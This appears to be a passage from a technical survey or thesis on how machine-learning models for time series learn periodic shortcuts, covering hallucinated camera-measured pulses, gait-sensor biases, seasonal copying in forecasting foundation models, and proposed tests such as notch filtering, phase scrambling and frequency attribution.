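Blood absorbs light, so skin changes colour slightly with every heartbeat, and a camera can measure a person's pulse from this change. In *Hallucinated Heartbeats*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2023) studied RPNet, a network that converts a video of a face into a pulse wave. They trained it on interviews with 86 people, averaging more than ten minutes each. Every training video showed a living person, so the correct output always contained a heartbeat.

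They then gave the network videos that had no pulse in them. For a street scene filmed from a car, it produced a wave that looked like a real pulse. One cycle had a dicrotic notch, the small dip after the main peak in real pulse waves. A nurse who saw only this output would have had no reason to suspect that it didn't come from a person.

RPNet produced a rhythm even when its input no longer had one. This failure is almost the opposite of the one in the footfall hypothesis, where a model that loses its rhythm stops taking steps.

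The difference may come partly from the training objective. With squared error, mean collapse would make a weak wave a sign of uncertainty. RPNet's training instead maximised the correlation between its output and the true pulse. Correlation ignores amplitude: if the output is ŷ and the true pulse is y,

corr(aŷ, y) = corr(ŷ, y) for any a > 0

A faint wave therefore scores the same as a strong one, so training does not reward the network for weakening its output when the evidence is poor. Speth and colleagues did not compare the two objectives, so this remains theoretical.

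### Learned rhythm or interference?

A street scene could contain a rhythm of its own, from the movement of the car or from objects passing at regular intervals. Speth and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by repeating a single frame of a face for the length of a video and adding random noise to every pixel. Nothing in such a video repeats at the rate of a heartbeat. The network still sometimes produced periodic components, at between 50 and 300 beats a minute, so the rhythm must have come from the network's own processing.

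Speth and colleagues observed that RPNet acted as a band-pass filter, which lets through only a certain range of frequencies. Any such filter turns random noise into something that rises and falls fairly regularly, and the narrower the range, the more regular the result. RPNet could therefore produce a regular wave without having learned what a heartbeat looks like. When a pulse is present, this filtering helps by removing noise outside the range of human heart rates. The dicrotic notch suggests that RPNet had also learned the shape of a pulse, but the notch appeared in only one cycle of one example.

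Some false rhythms have a physical source. In one of the test collections, people sit near a lamp that projects a changing pattern onto their skin. The colour of their skin varies in these videos, so a program that reports the lamp's rhythm has measured a real signal but attributed it to the wrong cause. Speth and colleagues treated these videos as attacks that a reliable system should detect. Retraining might help a network recognise them, but even a formula that involves no training could pick up the lamp's rhythm.

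False rhythms can also come from the software. In early experiments, Speth and colleagues found artificial frequencies in the output even when every frame of the input was the same. The network processed short, overlapping clips, and its default settings added blank frames at both ends of each clip. The sudden change from blank to picture produced a response that recurred with every clip. The researchers recommend repeating the first and last frames instead of adding blank ones.

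The researchers trained new versions of the network to stop it from producing a pulse when the video contained none. Half of the training examples had no pulse. These were either still frames with added noise or real videos with the frames in random order, and the training penalised any regular rhythm in the output for these examples. One version then produced near-random noise for the repeated frame, and another produced a much weaker wave for the street scene than for a real face. Neither had trained on street scenes, so the effect extended to at least one very different kind of video.

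Recognising a false pulse automatically was harder. The researchers trained a second program to judge from the output wave whether a video had contained a real pulse. Across all the test collections, it was right 73.7 percent of the time with the original network and 75.8 percent with the best of the new versions. In both cases, it judged every street scene to have a real pulse. A stricter program, trained only on real pulses, rejected every street scene when given the original network's output, but also rejected almost all of the real faces in one collection.

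The evidence for the false pulse is experimental, because the researchers controlled exactly what was in the videos. But they judged the waves by eye and showed only a few, so the study doesn't establish how often a user would see a convincing heartbeat.

### A pulse slower than the training data

Another result from the same study is more like the tempo problem. Speth and colleagues tested the original network on PURE, a collection of one-minute videos of ten people who sat still, talked or moved their heads. The network's pulse rates were wrong by an average of 13.2 beats a minute, compared with 3.4 on new videos from the collection it had trained on.

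The network failed on the PURE videos even though they contained all the information it needed. The pulse was clearly visible, and two older methods, which use fixed formulas to combine the colours of the skin, were wrong by less than one beat a minute on the same recordings.

Speth and colleagues suggest that the network failed on PURE because the average pulse rate there is lower than in the interviews. Its errors were strongly biased in one direction, as would be expected if it favoured the rates it had seen in training. A third collection gives this idea some support. It shows people playing a timed mathematical game meant to raise their heart rates, and the network's average error on it was 1.5 beats a minute. PURE and this third collection were both filmed at 30 frames a second, while the interviews were filmed at 90, so the frame rate alone can't explain the failure on PURE.

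This comparison is between datasets that differ in more than heart rate. People in PURE moved their heads deliberately in several of the recordings, while those playing the game kept fairly still. Changing the speed of the videos, much as Sturm did with the music, could separate the two explanations. If the network did well on sped-up PURE videos, its preference for certain rates would be the cause of its poor results on the originals.

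### The right foot in clinical gait data

Regularities other than rhythm can also mislead a model of walking. Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, trained networks to distinguish patients from healthy people using data from motion sensors on the head, lower back and both feet. Each participant walked ten metres, turned round and walked back. Each network computed a set of features for each sensor, then took a weighted average of the sets. Because training determined the weights, Sadeghsalehi used them as a measure of each sensor's importance.

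For patients with hip osteoarthritis, the right foot received 71 percent of the weight and the left foot 0.1 percent. For stroke patients, the figures were 77.4 percent and zero. This was surprising because both conditions often affect one side of the body, and doctors compare the two legs to detect them.

Sadeghsalehi looked for an explanation in the dataset's description, which listed 15 osteoarthritis patients with the disease in the right hip only and none in the left hip only. For the stroke patients, it listed 47 right, 2 left and 0 ambidextrous. Sadeghsalehi concluded that the networks had detected a bias in the data, in which nearly all one-sided cases affected the right side.

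The osteoarthritis figures fit that account, although only 15 of the 44 patients were one-sided cases. The stroke figures are much more doubtful. "Ambidextrous" describes hand preference, not the side a stroke affected, so the figures may well record handedness, which would not show which leg was impaired. The three numbers also add up to 49, but the study had 47 stroke patients.

The networks' other weights don't clearly support the explanation either. The right foot also received the most weight in the test for Parkinson's disease, at 52.5 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for the left. When the task was to distinguish Parkinson's disease from stroke, the right foot received only 1.5 percent. Sadeghsalehi suggests that the bias made the right foot useless to the network for this comparison. But if strokes had mostly impaired the right leg, that foot should have helped to tell the two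 groups apart.

Another, simpler reason the network might have ignored one foot is that it averaged each sensor's features over the whole recording before combining the sensors, so it couldn't compare the timing of left and right steps. This made a second foot sensor less useful to the network than it would be to a doctor. When two sensors provide similar information, chance differences at the start of training may determine which one the network relies on more. Sadeghsalehi trained only one network per task, and the margins of error reflect the choice of test recordings but not how results might vary with retraining. The test sets were also very small, with two osteoarthritis patients in one and eight stroke patients in another.

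The audit therefore offers only a possible explanation after the fact. It found a suspicious pattern in the weights and then a possible cause in the data, but it did not test whether changing the input changed the diagnosis. Mirroring the recordings, so that a problem in the right leg appeared in the left, would test this directly. If the network then missed patients it had previously identified, it depended on which leg was affected. Henter and colleagues mirrored their motion data during training, which would also remove this kind of bias.

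Sadeghsalehi also mentions that the groups may have differed in walking speed. Unlike the suspected cue, which isn't periodic, this possible cue is closely related to rhythm, because people who walk more slowly usually take fewer steps a minute. If the groups did differ, a network could identify many patients from the frequency of their steps, much as the ballroom network identified dances from their tempo. The study did not test this.

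### Knee angles with and without a rhythm

A motion model that relies heavily on the rhythm of walking might do badly on movements that have no regular rhythm. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report figures for both kinds of movement in *Beyond Gait*. They wanted to control an artificial knee, and pointed out that most existing methods assume a regular gait, although people also sit down, stand up and crouch. Their model estimates the angle of the right knee from the body's other joints during the last half-second.

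They tested it on recordings of a person who was not in the training data. Their analysis distinguishes movements with a stable rhythm, an unstable rhythm and no rhythm:

| Activity | Character of the movement | Average error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Stable rhythm | 3.45 |
| Smoking, with hesitant walking | Unstable rhythm | 5.53 |
| Walking a dog | Unstable rhythm | 6.08 |
| Giving directions | No regular rhythm | 3.19 |
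| Making purchases | No regular rhythm | 4.94 |
| Sitting down | No regular rhythm | 15.15 |

How rhythmic a movement is predicts these errors poorly. The model was slightly more accurate for someone giving directions than for someone walking, and its largest error was for sitting down. In a second collection of recordings, the error was 6.4 degrees for basketball, 7.4 for walking and running, and 14.7 for walking on uneven ground. People on uneven ground still take regular steps, but they have to adapt them to a surface that the model has no information about.

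The researchers attribute this to the other joints sometimes containing too little information about the knee. A person sitting on a chair can move one leg while the rest of the body stays still, so no model could work out the exact knee angle from the other joints. The model's uncertainty estimate also rose in such cases. By the standard used for the walking models, this is a harder task rather than a sign of a shortcut.

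One episode looks more like a failure caused by a lost rhythm. A dog suddenly pulled the person walking it, and the model's estimates were wrong until the person began to run. But the pull also moved the body passively, which broke the usual coordination between the joints, so it is unclear from the recording whether the lost rhythm or the broken coordination caused the error.

The training data included both rhythmic and irregular movements, so the test involved no shift from one to the other. A model trained only on steady walking would be more likely to learn this kind of shortcut, and testing it on the same irregular movements would show how much its performance dropped.

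Wang, Chen and colleagues note that half a second is too short for a complete gait cycle and infer that the model relies mainly on the relationships between joints. The model could still be using phase, however, because even a single pose can be enough to identify it in steady walking.

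## Forecasting: when a seasonal pattern stops

A forecasting model predicts the next values of a series from its past values, and a repeating pattern is often the most useful information in them. Electricity demand, for example, falls at night, rises in the morning and is usually lower at weekends than on working days. Forecasters call such a pattern seasonality, even when it repeats daily or weekly.

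The simplest way to use it is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one period ago. If the period is m readings and y is the series, then

forecast for time t = y(t − m)

With hourly readings, m is 24 for a daily cycle and 168 for a weekly one. The weekly forecast for 6 p.m. next Tuesday is the demand at 6 p.m. this Tuesday. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial series, notes that the rule repeats the latest reading if m is 1.

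This rule involves no training, so it can't learn a shortcut, but it shows the errors that result from relying entirely on a periodic pattern. If a Monday is a public holiday, the weekly forecast for that day will be too high because it copies an ordinary Monday. The forecast for the following Monday will then be too low because it copies the holiday.

The seasonal naive forecast recovers from a lasting change within one period. In *SynForecast* (2026), researchers added a sudden jump to artificial monthly series and changed nothing else. The jump affected this forecast only if it fell within the last season before the forecast. A neural network that saw only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but strongly affected by recent ones. A statistical method fitted to the whole history handled a jump six months back far better than either. The seasonal pattern continued after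 the jump, so the test covers a change of level, not the loss of the seasonal pattern.

### When a season is a shortcut

Daily and weekly cycles in electricity demand have lasting causes, since most people sleep at night and many offices close at weekends. The cycles will continue next year and probably occur in other cities too, so it is usually reasonable for a model to depend on them.

Relying on such a cycle meets the background section's test for a shortcut only if the input also contained information that would have remained predictive after the change. For example, a model might predict ordinary working-day demand for a holiday that falls on a weekday. If it receives only past demand, it may have no way of knowing that the next day is a holiday, so the error isn't evidence of a shortcut. If it also receives a calendar that marks holidays, it has probably learned one.

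A model cannot predict the start of a lockdown from past demand, so a forecast made the evening before will probably be wrong whatever the model has learned. A week later, the input contains seven days of the new pattern, and a model that still predicts the usual morning peak is failing to use that evidence.

When a machine changes speed, its vibration still repeats, but at a different frequency. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second on a machine that turns 25 times a second, so that its vibration repeats every 40 readings. If the machine slows to 20 turns a second, each cycle takes 50 readings, and a rule that copies the value from 40 readings ago is off by a fifth of a cycle. For a sine wave, the error's amplitude is then 18 percent larger than the vibration's, so predicting the average every time would be more accurate. A model could avoid this if it received the machine's speed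 or had already seen a few of the slower cycles, but not if the operator changed the speed after the model made its forecast.

### Holidays in Australian electricity demand

The 2022 collection *WOODS* includes a forecasting task designed around holidays. A small transformer predicts the next day's electricity demand in five Australian states from seven days of half-hourly readings. It also receives 42 older demand values and five time features: the minute, the hour, the day of the week, the day of the month and the day of the year. *WOODS* divides 13 years of data into 13 groups, one for each month and one for seven public holidays.

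The root mean squared error was 232 in-distribution, which is the average across all 13 periods, and 397 out-of-distribution, which is the error in the worst period. The model trained on all 13 periods, including the holidays, so "out-of-distribution" here doesn't mean that the period was missing from training. The published results don't name the worst period. The holidays are the obvious candidate, but it could also be a summer month with heatwaves that the model couldn't predict, because its inputs don't include temperature.

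If the holidays were the cause, the model had some of the information it needed. Five of the seven, including Christmas Day and Australia Day, have fixed dates, which the model could recognise from the time features. Good Friday and Easter Monday move from year to year and no input marked holidays, but the seven days before Easter Monday include Good Friday, when unusual demand would have been a clue.

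The model may also have had too few examples to learn from, since 13 years contain only about 13 Christmas Days. To compensate, the researchers gave the rarer periods more weight in training. The worst error was 397 with this weighting and 410 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers acknowledge that one period may be harder to predict than the others. Training a model on that period alone would help show how low the error could go, but they left this for future work. The gap between 232 and 397 therefore doesn't establish that the model relied on the ordinary weekly pattern despite having better information. The result also predates the models that forecasters now use. According to *WOODS*, large pretrained models for time series did not exist at the time.

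### Models that copy from their context

Developers train a time-series foundation model on a large collection of series, and users apply it to new ones without further training. The user supplies a stretch of history, called the context, and the model continues it. Some of these models appear to forecast partly by copying.

*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) turns this behaviour into a simple rule: find the earlier stretch of the context most similar to the last few readings, and copy whatever came next. On a perfectly periodic series, the rule does much the same as a seasonal naive forecast, except that nobody has to specify the period.

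They compared the copying rule with six pretrained models on 135 chaotic systems, simulated from equations in fields such as climate science and neuroscience. A chaotic system never repeats exactly but often returns close to an earlier state. Each model received 512 readings and predicted the next 300. The rule had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the systems' long-run behaviour. It needed about a millionth as much computation as Chronos, Amazon's pretrained model.

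Zhang and Gilpin then tried four other kinds of data. The heart recordings and electronic circuits were real measurements, and the other two were simulations. The table shows the average absolute error over 50 steps:

| Method | Turbulence | Heart recordings | Electronic circuits | Coupled oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | 0.403 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Chronos | 0.431 | 0.873 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
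| Chronos-Bolt | 0.567 | 0.752 | 0.349 | 0.961 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.510 | 0.723 | 0.196 | 0.624 |
| Time-MoE | 0.394 | 0.799 | 0.206 | 0.070 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.382 | 0.684 | 0.213 | 0.004 |
| DynaMix | 0.505 | 0.777 | 0.425 | 0.076 |

The rule's lead on the heart recordings is uncertain. Errors varied widely between recordings, and both Moirai-2.0 and Time-MoE had lower squared error than the rule.

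These results show that copying works well when the past nearly repeats itself, but not that all the models copy. Zhang and Gilpin had seen Chronos do so, but TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt had a different fault, with forecasts that soon flattened towards the mean. Chronos also beat the copying rule when the context was short, so it must also use other methods. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that their rule assumes the underlying behaviour stays the same, and none of their tests included a pattern that breaks.

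Yu and colleagues attribute the copying to how Chronos encodes its input. Chronos sorts each reading into one of a fixed set of bins and treats the bins like words. This makes the network's representations of similar values more distinct, so its attention concentrates almost entirely on the most relevant part of the context. Chronos-Bolt processes the readings as continuous numbers and spreads its attention more widely. Yu and colleagues think copying helps with chaotic systems but may hurt in tasks that require combining information from across the context.

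Because Chronos is trained with a cross-entropy loss, it is also less likely to average the possible futures. When a series switched at random between 0 and 1, it still predicted one or the other, so a definite-looking forecast from Chronos is not evidence that the periodic pattern is still there. In another test, Yu and colleagues added outliers to a sine wave. Chronos performed well on average but sometimes included an outlier in its forecast, much as the seasonal naive rule copies a holiday's value into the following week.

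### Continuing a rhythm after it has stopped

Newer models are very good at continuing a steady cycle. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, gave Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 200 readings of a slightly noisy sine wave and had them forecast the next 200. They varied the cycle length from 5 to 100 readings and kept the noise the same. Both models reproduced every cycle length.

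The models did worse on a zigzag that rose and fell in straight lines. Chronos-2 lost the pattern when the line reversed every 50 readings or more, and TimesFM-2.5 when it reversed every 25 or more. The zigzag is periodic, although Jander and colleagues present it as a test of structural breaks. When it reverses every 50 readings, it repeats every 100, the same period as the longest sine wave, which Chronos-2 continued correctly. Having only two cycles in the context therefore can't fully explain why Chronos-2 lost the zigzag.

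Jander and colleagues suggest that the training data favoured smooth cycles. Of the 23 datasets used to train Chronos-2, 11 concern energy or transport, where daily and weekly patterns are likely. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a model on different data.

Other experiments show that a model can have the right information and make little use of it. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, gave models an exact copy of the series they had to predict, running 48 steps ahead, so the input already contained every value to be predicted. For a random walk, the copy reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a last-value forecast. The result was similar for water levels on the Delaware River, where an upstream gauge leads another by about 14 hours. Adding the upstream readings cut Chronos-2's error by only 6 percent,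 compared with 24 percent for a linear model with 840 parameters.

How the user supplies the information matters. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 the second series' values for the forecast period itself, it predicted a random walk almost perfectly. A holiday calendar can be supplied the same way, so the model may well be able to use one, though a holiday marker gives much less information than a copy of the answer. A random walk has no season, so the failures on random walks show underused information, not dependence on a rhythm.

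Training on changing data can teach a model to adapt. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on short sequences in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed partway through. The transformers' error jumped at the change and then fell, closely matching the error of a statistical method that weighs every possible change point. Models given the exact change point recovered faster. Giving the change point to a pretrained forecasting model, without retraining it, also improved its forecasts of infectious disease and of market volatility around US central bank announcements.

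None of these experiments tests a pretrained forecaster on a rhythm that stops partway through the context. The 2026 essay *Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* proposes a suitable measure, the number of readings a model needs after a break before its error returns to the earlier average.

Simple rules provide a standard for judging how quickly a pretrained model recovers. If hourly demand with a weekly cycle suddenly becomes constant, the seasonal naive forecast takes 168 readings to recover. Zhang and Gilpin's rule could recover much sooner. If it matches the last 10 readings and there is no noise, it needs only 20 constant readings to find a constant stretch to copy. Before that, it may match part of the old cycle and start the rhythm again. A pretrained model that took longer than a week would recover more slowly than either rule.

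This measure is flawed because if the series is noisier after the break, the error may never return to its old level, however well the model adapts. A fairer measure would compare the model's error with that of the best possible forecast under the new conditions.

### Can seasonal benchmarks reveal the weakness?

Zhang and Gilpin want benchmarks that simple repetition can't solve, and the *Position* essay argues that researchers should rely less on fixed benchmarks. Both raise the concern that a model that mainly continues past patterns will score well on benchmarks where those patterns rarely stop.

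Current scores partly support this. *t0* (2026) reports that every model compared on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks built from 50 recent datasets, did better on strongly seasonal series. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) also finds the largest gains on seasonal and structurally rich series.

But the best models do more than repeat the last season. Most of these benchmarks divide a model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so a score below 1 means the model had the lower error. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM 3.0 scored between 0.51 and 0.70 on eight groups of short-range forecasting tasks, and Chronos-2 scored between 0.52 and 0.71. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduced TIME, reports that pretrained models had a larger advantage over the seasonal naive forecast on series whose statistical properties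 change over time.

Not all benchmark series are strongly seasonal. In three of the eight groups, repeating the latest reading worked better than repeating the last season. Many of the *IND-Eval* tasks have no seasonal pattern, so their scores can't measure what happens when one stops.

A good relative score can also hide a failure, because the seasonal naive forecast used as the baseline also fails when the pattern breaks. Suppose a factory closes and its demand drops from 100 to 40. The seasonal naive forecast of 100 is wrong by 60. A model that predicts 82 is wrong by 42, so its relative score is 42/60 = 0.7. That looks respectable, even though the forecast is more than twice the true demand.

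Rare breaks in a seasonal pattern are also hard to see in an average error. Seven holidays make up about 2 percent of the days in a year, so if a model's error doubled on those days, its average absolute error for the year would rise by only about 2 percent.

The objection therefore holds for overall scores but not for seasonal data as such. To test what happens when a seasonal pattern stops, researchers need series with a strong pattern and a separate score for the period after the break. The Australian task comes close because it treats holidays as a separate group, but its published summary gives only the average and the worst result.

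The breaks must also be new to the model. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 6 percent of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data. A model trained on a series containing a lockdown might reproduce the fall in demand from memory. Researchers can avoid this by generating new series, as *Foundation or Formula?* does, and stopping the rhythm at a point they choose.

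## Detection: testing whether a model depends on a rhythm

An experimenter can test whether a trained model depends on a rhythm by changing the rhythm in the input, leaving the rest alone, and checking how the output changes. The main difficulty is that an edit can make the input unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Each test therefore needs a control edit that disturbs the input about as much but leaves the rhythm intact. If the model does clearly worse after the test edit than after the control edit, it probably depends on the rhythm.

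### Removing the rhythm

A notch filter removes a narrow band of frequencies and leaves the rest. A notch at 50 Hz, for example, removes the mains hum from a recording made in Europe. If a classifier makes more mistakes on the filtered recordings, it depended on something in that band. This tests only whether the model needs the rhythm to be present, not how it uses the rhythm, because the filter removes the frequency and phase too.

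The filter also removes any useful signal in the same band. The matching control removes an equal amount of energy (squared amplitude) from another band. If the hum is the strongest part of the spectrum, no other band that narrow contains as much energy, so the control has to cover a wider one.

The type of filter can also affect the test result. The Fourier transform converts a series into a set of waves, each with its own amplitude and phase. A program can delete some of these waves by setting their amplitudes to zero before converting back, but this can create new patterns. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a recording of a man saying "one". Keeping only the waves between 124 and 130 Hz produced false oscillations, mostly in the first third of a second. A conventional filter of the same length did not produce them. A model tested on the recording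 with zeroed waves might react to the false oscillations instead of the missing frequencies.

Another version of the test removes the band before training. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) did this with a network that detects faulty machines by their sound. On one set of machines, the AUC was 0.735 with the full spectrum, 0.630 without the frequencies below 1,600 Hz and 0.768 without those above 6,400 Hz. On another set, removing the highest frequencies lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.69.

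Training a new model on hum-free recordings shows how much information the rest of the spectrum contains, but not what the original model used, so it is most informative alongside a test of the original model. If the original model fails without the hum but the new one does well, the original relied on the hum as a shortcut and failed to use other good evidence in the recordings.

### The rhythm alone, or against the answer

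An experimenter can also give the model the rhythm and almost nothing else, as Sturm did with bursts of noise. Switching the rhythm on and off tests whether the model responds to its presence, and changing its rate tests whether the model responds to its frequency. The experimenter can test phase this way only if the model produces an output at every moment, because the test checks whether the output keeps time with the rhythm.

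A bare rhythm is very unfamiliar input, and a classifier has to label even meaningless input. A suitable control contains the same bursts at irregular intervals, which keeps the energy but removes the rhythm.

A baseline is necessary because a network can sometimes identify the correct class from randomly chosen frequencies. Brüsch and colleagues kept a random tenth of the frequency components in each recording and measured the probability that a network still gave to the correct class. The average was 0.21 for spoken digits but 0.81 for heart recordings. A probability of 0.8 from a suspected cue alone would therefore be strong evidence that the network depends on that cue in the digit task, but no evidence in the heart task.

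A conflict test keeps the real evidence in an input but pairs it with a rhythm associated with a different answer. For example, if only patients' recordings contained hum in the training data, an experimenter could test whether the model depends on the hum's presence by adding it to a healthy volunteer's recording. The control would be to add the same hum to a patient's recording, where it agrees with the diagnosis. To test whether the model depends on a rhythm's frequency, the experimenter could change the frequency in a recording to one typical of another class.

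To test whether a model depends on a rhythm's phase, the experimenter can shift the rhythm in time. If a walker's stride takes one second, shifting the sway by half a second puts it out of step with the feet. A full-second shift puts it back in step, so it is a good control as long as the pace is steady. Both shifts preserve the sway's usual strength and frequency, so neither version should be very unfamiliar to the model.

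A model that depends on the rhythm can still answer correctly when the rhythm conflicts with the other evidence, if that evidence is stronger. The model's confidence is therefore a more sensitive measure than its final label, since even a weak dependence should lower its confidence in the correct answer.

### Changing the speed

Time-stretching a recording tests whether the model depends on the suspected cue's frequency, but it also changes the speed of every other pattern in the recording. When the cue can be separated from the rest, changing only the cue is better. For mains hum, the experimenter can replace the 50 Hz wave with a 60 Hz wave of equal strength.

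Sturm used pitch shifting as the control for stretched music. For sensor readings, the experimenter can create a control by stretching a series and then compressing it back to its original length. This restores the original speed but keeps most of the distortion from resampling.

Stretching a path in time is a poor test for a walking model. Playing the path 5 percent more slowly also lowers the character's walking speed, so the correct output changes along with the cue.

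### Scrambling the phases

Phase scrambling keeps the amplitude of each frequency in the input but randomizes its phase. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) explains that this corresponds to the hypothesis that the signal is a stationary linear Gaussian process with a given spectrum. Under this hypothesis, the signal is random noise whose only structure is the strength of each frequency.

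After scrambling, a steady sine wave remains a steady sine wave with the same frequency, but it starts at a different point in its cycle and is no longer aligned with the rest of the signal. Short events change much more. A click consists of many waves whose peaks coincide, and scrambling misaligns those peaks, so the click becomes a hiss that lasts for the whole recording. Speech and music lose the sharp beginnings of their sounds in the same way, and a model may fail because of that.

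To test a single rhythm, the experimenter should randomise the phase only at its frequency and, as a control, only at another frequency with equal energy. *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* (2017) describes a related method for networks that process brain recordings. It changes either the amplitude or the phase of chosen frequencies and measures how each filter in the network responds. If the input has several channels, the experimenter must also decide whether to shift their phases by the same amount. Equal shifts preserve the timing between channels, such as between a walker's sideways movement and turning, which independent shifts would destroy.

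Scrambling the phases can also change how often high and low values occur, which makes the input even less familiar to the model. IAAFT repeatedly adjusts the scrambled series to restore the original values and spectrum, but *Surrogate-assisted network analysis of nonlinear time series* (2016) found that this can bring back relationships between the phases, which the test is meant to remove. Plain scrambling is therefore a cleaner test of phase, though it produces less natural input than IAAFT.

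*Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) used both methods on brain recordings, along with block shuffling, which cuts a recording into pieces and rearranges them. When the suspected cue is a rhythm, block length matters because a steady rhythm continues smoothly across the joins if every block contains a whole number of cycles. With other lengths, the phase jumps at most joins.

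A model may depend on the relative timing of waves without depending on their absolute phase. *FourierQK* (2026) reports tests that altered the internal signals determining which positions a trained transformer attends to. Shifting every frequency by 45 degrees left the error close to its normal level, at 1.617, while discarding all phase information raised it to 4.097. The footfall hypothesis predicts a different pattern, because shifting the sway would move it relative to the feet.

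Scrambling is less useful for explaining a difference between two datasets, such as recorded and synthetic paths. One test is to scramble both and see whether the difference remains. *Decomposing spectral and phasic differences in non-linear features between datasets* (2020) shows that a test of this kind can wrongly detect an effect of phase when two series have identical phases and differ only in their spectra. It is more direct to remove the suspected cue from one dataset and add it to the other.

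### A protocol for the footfall hypothesis

The first step in such a test of the footfall hypothesis would be to check whether the cue exists. Foot contacts in the original motion capture give the phase of the stride at every frame. An experimenter can then average the sideways and turning velocities at each phase over many strides to estimate the ripple that the Gaussian filter left in the control signal. If the averages are flat, the signal contains no steady footfall cue of this kind, which is evidence against the hypothesis that doesn't require running a model.

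The next step is to subtract this ripple from recorded paths that the models did not train on. A notch filter would be awkward because a four-second clip can't separate frequencies less than about 0.25 Hz apart, and people don't walk at a perfectly steady pace. Heavier smoothing would be simpler but would also flatten real turns. For example, a Gaussian filter half a second wide reduces a weave that repeats every four seconds by about a quarter.

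In the earlier illustration, a 2 cm sway left a sideways ripple of 3.7 cm per second after filtering. Subtracting this ripple moves the path by at most 6 mm, which viewers are unlikely to notice. The control removes the same amount of energy from the same velocities, but at frequencies away from the stride.

The experimenter then adds a ripple to constant forward paths. The ripple must match that of real walkers at the same speed in strength, frequency, and the timing between sideways movement and turning. Its starting phase can be random because the character has not taken any steps yet.

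A better control for this edit adds a ripple of equal energy to the forward speed, twice per stride. This ripple occurs in real walking but doesn't distinguish left from right. A ripple in sideways speed at the wrong frequency would be a poor control, because a model that multiplies sideways speed by a fixed gain would swing the leg at that frequency too.

All the paths should involve ordinary forward walking, unlike many of the original synthetic paths. The experimenter would run every version of every path through the RNN, the VAE, MoGlow and MoGlow's altered versions. The VAE and MoGlow need several random draws per path. The experimenter would collect ratings and measure how far the legs swing, how much the feet slide and when each foot lands.

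For the RNN and the VAE, the two main explanations predict different results:

| Path | If the models rely on the ripple | If they rely on other features of recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Steps as before | Steps as before |
| Recorded, ripple removed | Legs swing less and feet slide | Steps as before |
| Recorded, equal energy removed elsewhere | Little change | Little change |
| Constant | Legs hardly swing | Legs hardly swing |
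| Constant, ripple added | Steps return | Legs hardly swing |
| Constant, forward ripple added | Body may bob, but legs hardly swing | Legs hardly swing |

Even if the added ripple restores the steps, it may do so only by making the path look more like the training data. Shifting the ripple by half a cycle would settle this. If a model uses the ripple's phase, the left foot should land where the right foot landed before. The swap should be especially clear in the RNN because it has no random input. The linear example in the theory section also predicts that halving the ripple's strength will make the foot swing about half as far.

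The tests would confirm the hypothesis for a model if removing the ripple suppressed the model's steps, adding the ripple restored them, and shifting it by half a cycle swapped which foot stepped. They would refute it if the model stepped normally on recorded paths without the ripple, and adding the ripple to constant paths had no effect.

The results can also be mixed. If removing the ripple did no harm but adding it restored the steps, the model was able to use the ripple but had other cues in the recorded paths, such as changes of speed. If removing the ripple did harm but adding an artificial one didn't help, the model may need several cues together, or the artificial ripple may not have been realistic enough.

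MoGlow should change little under any of these edits, because it can time its steps from its own recent poses. Adding a ripple also shouldn't fix the version without data dropout, because Henter and colleagues attributed that version's failure to poor control. If it did, their separate explanation for that failure would be in doubt.

### Attribution to frequencies

Changing the input requires some idea of which rhythm to change. Attribution can suggest one by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a time series, these parts are normally individual readings, which works well for a spike but poorly for a rhythm, whose contribution is spread across many readings.

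*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* offers a way to score frequencies without retraining the model. The method converts the input into waves and adds a layer in front of the model that converts them back into readings. The model's output stays exactly the same, but the waves are now its input, so an attribution method can score them. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a network, the score of wave k is

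Rₖ = rₖ Σₙ cos(2πkn/N − φₖ) Rₙ/xₙ

Here xₙ is one of the N readings, Rₙ is its score, and rₖ and φₖ are the amplitude and phase of the wave. Dividing by xₙ turns each reading's score back into a weight, which the formula then compares with the wave.

Calculating scores for the readings and then taking their Fourier transform is equivalent to scoring the frequencies directly if the scores are plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each reading. But many methods multiply the gradient by the input, and for these the two procedures give different results.

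Suppose a model detects a wave by multiplying each reading by cos θ and adding up the results. If the input is also cos θ, the score of each reading is

cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ

The Fourier transform of these scores has peaks at zero and at twice the true frequency, but none at the true frequency. A walker's 1 Hz sway would show up at 2 Hz and could easily be mistaken for the rhythm of individual steps. With the added layer, dividing by the input leaves cos θ, and the whole score appears at the true frequency.

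The simpler procedure can also find a rhythm that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model only averages its readings, and the input is 1 + cos θ over a whole number of cycles. The cosine averages to zero, so it contributes nothing to the output. But the scores are proportional to 1 + cos θ, so their Fourier transform has a peak at the cosine's frequency. The added layer correctly gives the cosine a score of zero.

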